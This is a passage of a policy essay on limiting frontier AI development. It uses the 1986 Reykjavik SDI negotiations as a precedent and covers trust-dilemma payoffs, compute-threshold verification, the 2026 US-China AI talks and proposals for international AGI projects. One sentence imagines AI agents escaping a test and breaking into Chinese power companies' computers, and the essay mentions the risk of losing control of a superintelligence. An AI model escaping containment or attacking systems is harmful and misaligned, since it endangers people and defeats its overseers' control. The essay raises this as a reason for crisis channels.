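The larger difficulty is that research agencies have little to withhold from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not need their grants. Defence contracts, federal land for data centres and access to laboratory data would give the government more influence, at least over companies that wanted them. A company could still decide that these benefits did not justify accepting the limits, leave the consortium as Micron and LSI Logic left SEMATECH, and train the same model with its own money.

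## Agreeing limits with a rival state

A US law could bind an American company that left a consortium, but not China. The closest precedent for two rival states limiting a government research programme is the failed negotiation in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told each other that they were willing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years, but they left without an agreement because they could not settle whether research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, had to stay in the laboratory.

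### The shield and the treaty

Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. Its purpose was to find out by the early 1990s whether the United States could shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit quotes White House staff who favoured several layers of defence, to attack a missile as it rose, crossed space and came down. An internal paper published by the same office puts the planned cost at $26 billion over five years.

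Nuclear deterrence depended on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If a shield could stop most of the Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike, the United States might be less afraid to strike first. The Soviets also worried that tests in space would lead to offensive weapons there, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 already limited such defences. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted the two passages that caused the dispute. In Article V, each country promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. But Agreed Statement D, an addition to the treaty, said the two countries would discuss limits if anyone created defences using "other physical principles", which most obviously meant lasers.

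In October 1985 the Reagan administration began to argue that Statement D allowed it to develop and test such systems, even in space, as long as it did not deploy them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this "broad" reading. Senator Sam Nunn studied the Senate's ratification debates and concluded that the "narrow" reading was correct. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that both countries had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years. The internal paper had noted that the narrow reading allowed the whole $26 billion programme, so the administration did not yet need the broad one.

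Even under the narrow reading, it was unclear whether the treaty allowed certain tests. It covered components that could do the job of an interceptor, a launcher or a radar, so an engineer could test a laser too weak for those jobs and say that it was not a component. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the treaty gave too little guidance on the meaning of terms like "component".

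### The last session at Reykjavik

Gorbachev brought a package of proposals under which the two countries would halve their long-range nuclear weapons, remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. During that time, they would keep any work on space-based defences inside laboratories.

By the final session, on 12 October, the offers had grown. Reagan proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either country could deploy defences. Gorbachev wanted to include bombers. According to the State Department's *Cold War* (1986), the American record of the session, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said "Let's do it."

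Gorbachev then returned to the question of confining tests to the laboratory. His text banned tests in space of any part of a missile defence, while Reagan's allowed any testing the ABM Treaty permitted, which under the broad reading included tests in space. Reagan suggested leaving the question for a later meeting in Washington, but Gorbachev replied that without agreement on it there was no package.

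Reagan's technical objection was that researchers eventually have to test outdoors what they develop in the laboratory. His political objection was probably more important. He had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and conservative critics had been attacking him since before he left for Iceland. He also believed Congress would not pay for a programme confined to laboratories.

Gorbachev had a similar problem. According to the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, he said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he destroyed his missiles while the Americans tested missile defenses in space. Reagan complained that they were losing a historic agreement over one word.

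Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev claimed that SDI worked. Reagan said that later leaders might find it too expensive to deploy. He compared it to a gas mask, kept in case a madman built nuclear missiles again, and offered to share it. Gorbachev was more worried that ten years of testing would leave the United States ready to deploy a shield just as the last Soviet missiles were eliminated. In *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of both governments' documents, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) write that abolishing nuclear weapons would have required "an exceptional level of trust".

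### What they could agree in 1987

Within weeks, Soviet officials were hinting that the meaning of "laboratory" was negotiable, according to remarks collected in the CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik*. Roald Sagdeyev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, said that some tests could take place in space because scientists considered crewed space stations to be orbital laboratories. The press also reported his suggestion that a laser's power could determine whether it was permitted. Limiting power was a much better idea, because both governments could write a number into a treaty and try to measure lasers against it.

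Reagan objected in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that the Soviets had tied every other agreement to killing SDI. Early the next year, American visitors to Moscow, including Henry Kissinger, similarly advised the Soviets to negotiate each issue separately (National Security Archive, 2019).

Gorbachev came to agree. He told the Politburo that untying the package would make the biggest impression on world opinion, according to minutes published by the National Security Archive. In February 1987 he offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. The treaty eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. Both leaders had already accepted on-site inspection in principle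 at Reykjavik, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. SDI continued, but the United States never deployed the planned shield in space.

Missiles were much easier to limit than research. Inspectors could count missiles and watch crews cut them up. Satellites could photograph a large radar, such as the one at Krasnoyarsk that Reagan said violated the ABM Treaty, but they could not see an experiment indoors. The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about which experiments the treaty covered.

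The hardest problem may have been that nobody knew what SDI was worth. A government that gives up a missile knows what it is losing, but Reagan would have been giving up whatever SDI might become, which was also what Gorbachev feared.

### When cautious states still race

Two states can both prefer mutual restraint and still race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates this with a simple game about building superintelligence. The table uses the paper's invented payoffs, with state A's payoff first in each cell.

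| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 for holding back too and 2 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Each state therefore does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

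Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. A can expect 10p from holding back. From racing it can expect 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. It should therefore hold back if

10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9, or about 11%.

That is a low bar, but it depends on the numbers. Here are some other assumptions and the confidence that A would need.

| Assumption | Confidence A needs in B's restraint |
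|---|---|
| The original payoffs | 11% |
| Being left behind is worth −50 | 86% |
| The same, but each side has a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time | 36% |
| A expects to win any race safely, which is worth 9 to it | 90% |
| Racing alone is worth 12 | No level is enough |

In the second row, A is afraid that B could dominate it permanently, so it won't accept even a small chance of being cheated. Inspections help in the third row because A would usually discover the cheating early enough to join the race, which would leave both states with 1. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. The same inspections would solve it too, because a state that cheated could expect only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1, less than the 10 it would get from keeping its promise.

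A large lead can make a state so confident of winning that it sees little reason to stop, as in the fourth row, but it also makes stopping safer. If inspectors needed six months to find a secret project and the rival needed two years to catch up, the leader would have time to start again. The trailing state would have no such margin, so it might insist on better inspections than the leader wanted to allow.

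### Do the reasons for racing favour cooperation?

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would decide a war and that governments are rational and well informed. They take both assumptions from people who want the United States to build superintelligence first, then ask what else would follow.

One consequence is a greater risk of war, since rivals would have good reason to sabotage or attack such a project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons a rival might hold back. It might not have noticed the danger, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might not know about the project, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Or it might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on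 their work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

They also argue that a system would have to improve extremely quickly to overpower every other military, including those with slightly older AI. Safety methods that had worked on earlier versions might then fail, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country's democracy.

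A government might accept all of this and still race, as Katzke and Futerman's own example shows. Suppose the United States saw a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States did not. If it considered both outcomes equally bad, it would build one. An agreement that reduced the second chance to 5% would reverse that decision. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

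Supporters of racing can fairly answer that nobody is building superintelligence as a separate project. Companies release general models that write software and answer customers, each somewhat better than the last. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They expected a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary commercial work. So far it has not, because companies use similar models and data centres both to serve customers and to develop the next generation. The payoff table leaves out the large economic and military benefits that a government would give up by stopping this work too early.

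Katzke and Futerman are also too optimistic about enforcement. They think two rational governments would hardly need it, because neither would have a reason to cheat. But in their game, it is rational for both to race if each expects the other to. Reagan and Gorbachev both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but each still feared what the other might do with ten years of research.

Their argument is more persuasive if both governments come to believe that a sudden leap in AI is close. The dangers of racing would then be hard to dismiss, and a narrow agreement might be possible. But the governments would need inspections that already worked, which they would be unlikely to have unless they had started developing them years earlier.

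### What inspectors could see

Most proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, describes agreements that set a compute threshold, either an amount of computation or a processing speed, above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to check all the hardware above the threshold. This resembles Sagdeyev's limit on laser power. The survey covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics chips, and the technical feasibility of the methods but not whether governments would accept them.

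Suppose the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the published estimate for Grok 4. A site with 100,000 standard AI chips from 2023 or 2024 would need about 290 days to reach it and would draw roughly 140 megawatts. Satellites could easily find a building using that much power. But the site would account for only about 0.5% of the world's AI data centre capacity, so inspectors would also have to find out which of many similar buildings was being used to train a model rather than serve customers.

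| Activity | Possible checks | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Making and owning AI chips | Sales records, counts inside data centres | Smuggled chips, consumer graphics chips |
| Building large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | What the computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Monitoring of chips, limits on the links between them | Runs spread over many small sites |
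| Small experiments | Whistleblowers, auditors inside companies | Most of them |
| New algorithms | Whistleblowers, auditors inside companies | Nearly all of them |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests slowing the connections between chips. Ordinary training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange results, while a finished model can answer each customer using a small group of chips. Slower connections would therefore hinder training more than answering customers. Under the draft, an owner would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not be sure how it was using them, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off.

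This would work less well for reinforcement learning, because a model practising tasks could look to an inspector a lot like one serving customers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how inspectors could exclude some data centres from monitoring because they had too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large training run. Better methods of distributed training would undermine this by letting a developer combine many small sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would draw about 1.4 megawatts per site and be much harder to find than one site with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart hope for chips that can run models but are very inefficient at training them, though some current chips designed for running models are still too efficient at training.

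Algorithms are the largest gap. If new methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years a developer could do with 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP what had once taken 10²⁷. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspect more and more ordinary computing. They would also struggle to detect the research behind those methods. The largest of Ai2's Olmicro models used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute set as the hypothetical threshold, and experiments of that size can teach researchers something useful about training larger models.

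Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because checks thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. A Chinese inspector who could see exactly what an American chip was calculating might be able to steal the model. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers used for large training runs away from those that run military AI, which would help protect military secrets but not the companies' secrets.

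Reagan could have confined SDI's tests to laboratories by giving an order, because the government was paying for them. A president who signed an AI treaty would probably need Congress to pass a law covering privately funded training. If a public consortium trained the largest models on a few government-controlled sites, foreign inspectors would have less to check, but China might be quicker to see the work as a weapons programme.

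### The US-China talks of 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They planned the next exchange for November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share. The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

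President Trump, who had already refused to slow development, said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quoted him as saying that the leading country does not open up its work to the other. His reasoning matches that of the confident leader in the payoff table. Inspections would require the kind of openness he rejected.

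An incident channel could be useful without requiring much openness. Suppose AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into Chinese power companies' computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick and credible warning could prevent them from retaliating, even if neither government had agreed to any limits.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned abruptly over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

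Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). They expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. None of the agreements reported from the September and November meetings limits what AI either country may train.

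The incident channel follows the approach that worked in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union handled a manageable problem separately from the hardest one. Chip controls could undo that separation, because China might refuse to discuss limits on training until it could buy more American chips, much as Gorbachev refused to cut missiles without limits on SDI. The United States would probably resist loosening the controls, because they help preserve its lead.

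American officials may also see the chip controls as a source of leverage. After Reykjavik, White House staff argued that SDI had brought the Soviets back to the negotiating table. That may have been true, but Reagan never offered to trade SDI for the missiles. Chip controls could help win limits on Chinese training only if the United States were willing to relax some of them in return.

### Projects that would require restraint

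Some proposals would write restraint into the rules for joining an international project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models its project on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. China could join later.

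Members would agree not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without the project's approval. Even with approval, they would have to let the project check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed outside but respected the same threshold would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of the models. Countries that broke it would lose all trade in AI.

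The United States would hold 52% of the votes, the other eight founders 15% together, and later members up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds, which the nine founders could just reach with their combined 67%. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights. Every founder's leadership would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

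If its members kept their promises, the project could pause for several months without losing ground to any of them. The plan would be a much worse deal for China, which would have to give up independent frontier training in return for a small minority of the votes. The threat of losing AI trade would also put limited pressure on China, because American controls already keep many advanced chips out of the country. Forethought's author calls the plan unfinished and has become more doubtful about it since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

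*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computers, data and researchers to build frontier models of their own. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion, which is too much for most of these countries to keep paying alone.

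The plan's main aim is independence from American and Chinese suppliers. It includes a commitment to responsible development but no ban on training outside the partnership, so it could add a third competitor at the frontier, which would make an agreement on restraint harder. If a state thought each of two rivals was 90% likely to hold back, independently of the other, it would put the chance of both holding back at only 81%.

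The partnership could still make American and Chinese restraint more likely if its members used their position in the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that countries like the Netherlands could threaten to withhold such equipment from the United States if it tried to build AGI alone. They could also make sales conditional on inspections. That threat would have more effect on the United States than on China, which already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so these countries might have to offer China some equipment in return for allowing inspections.
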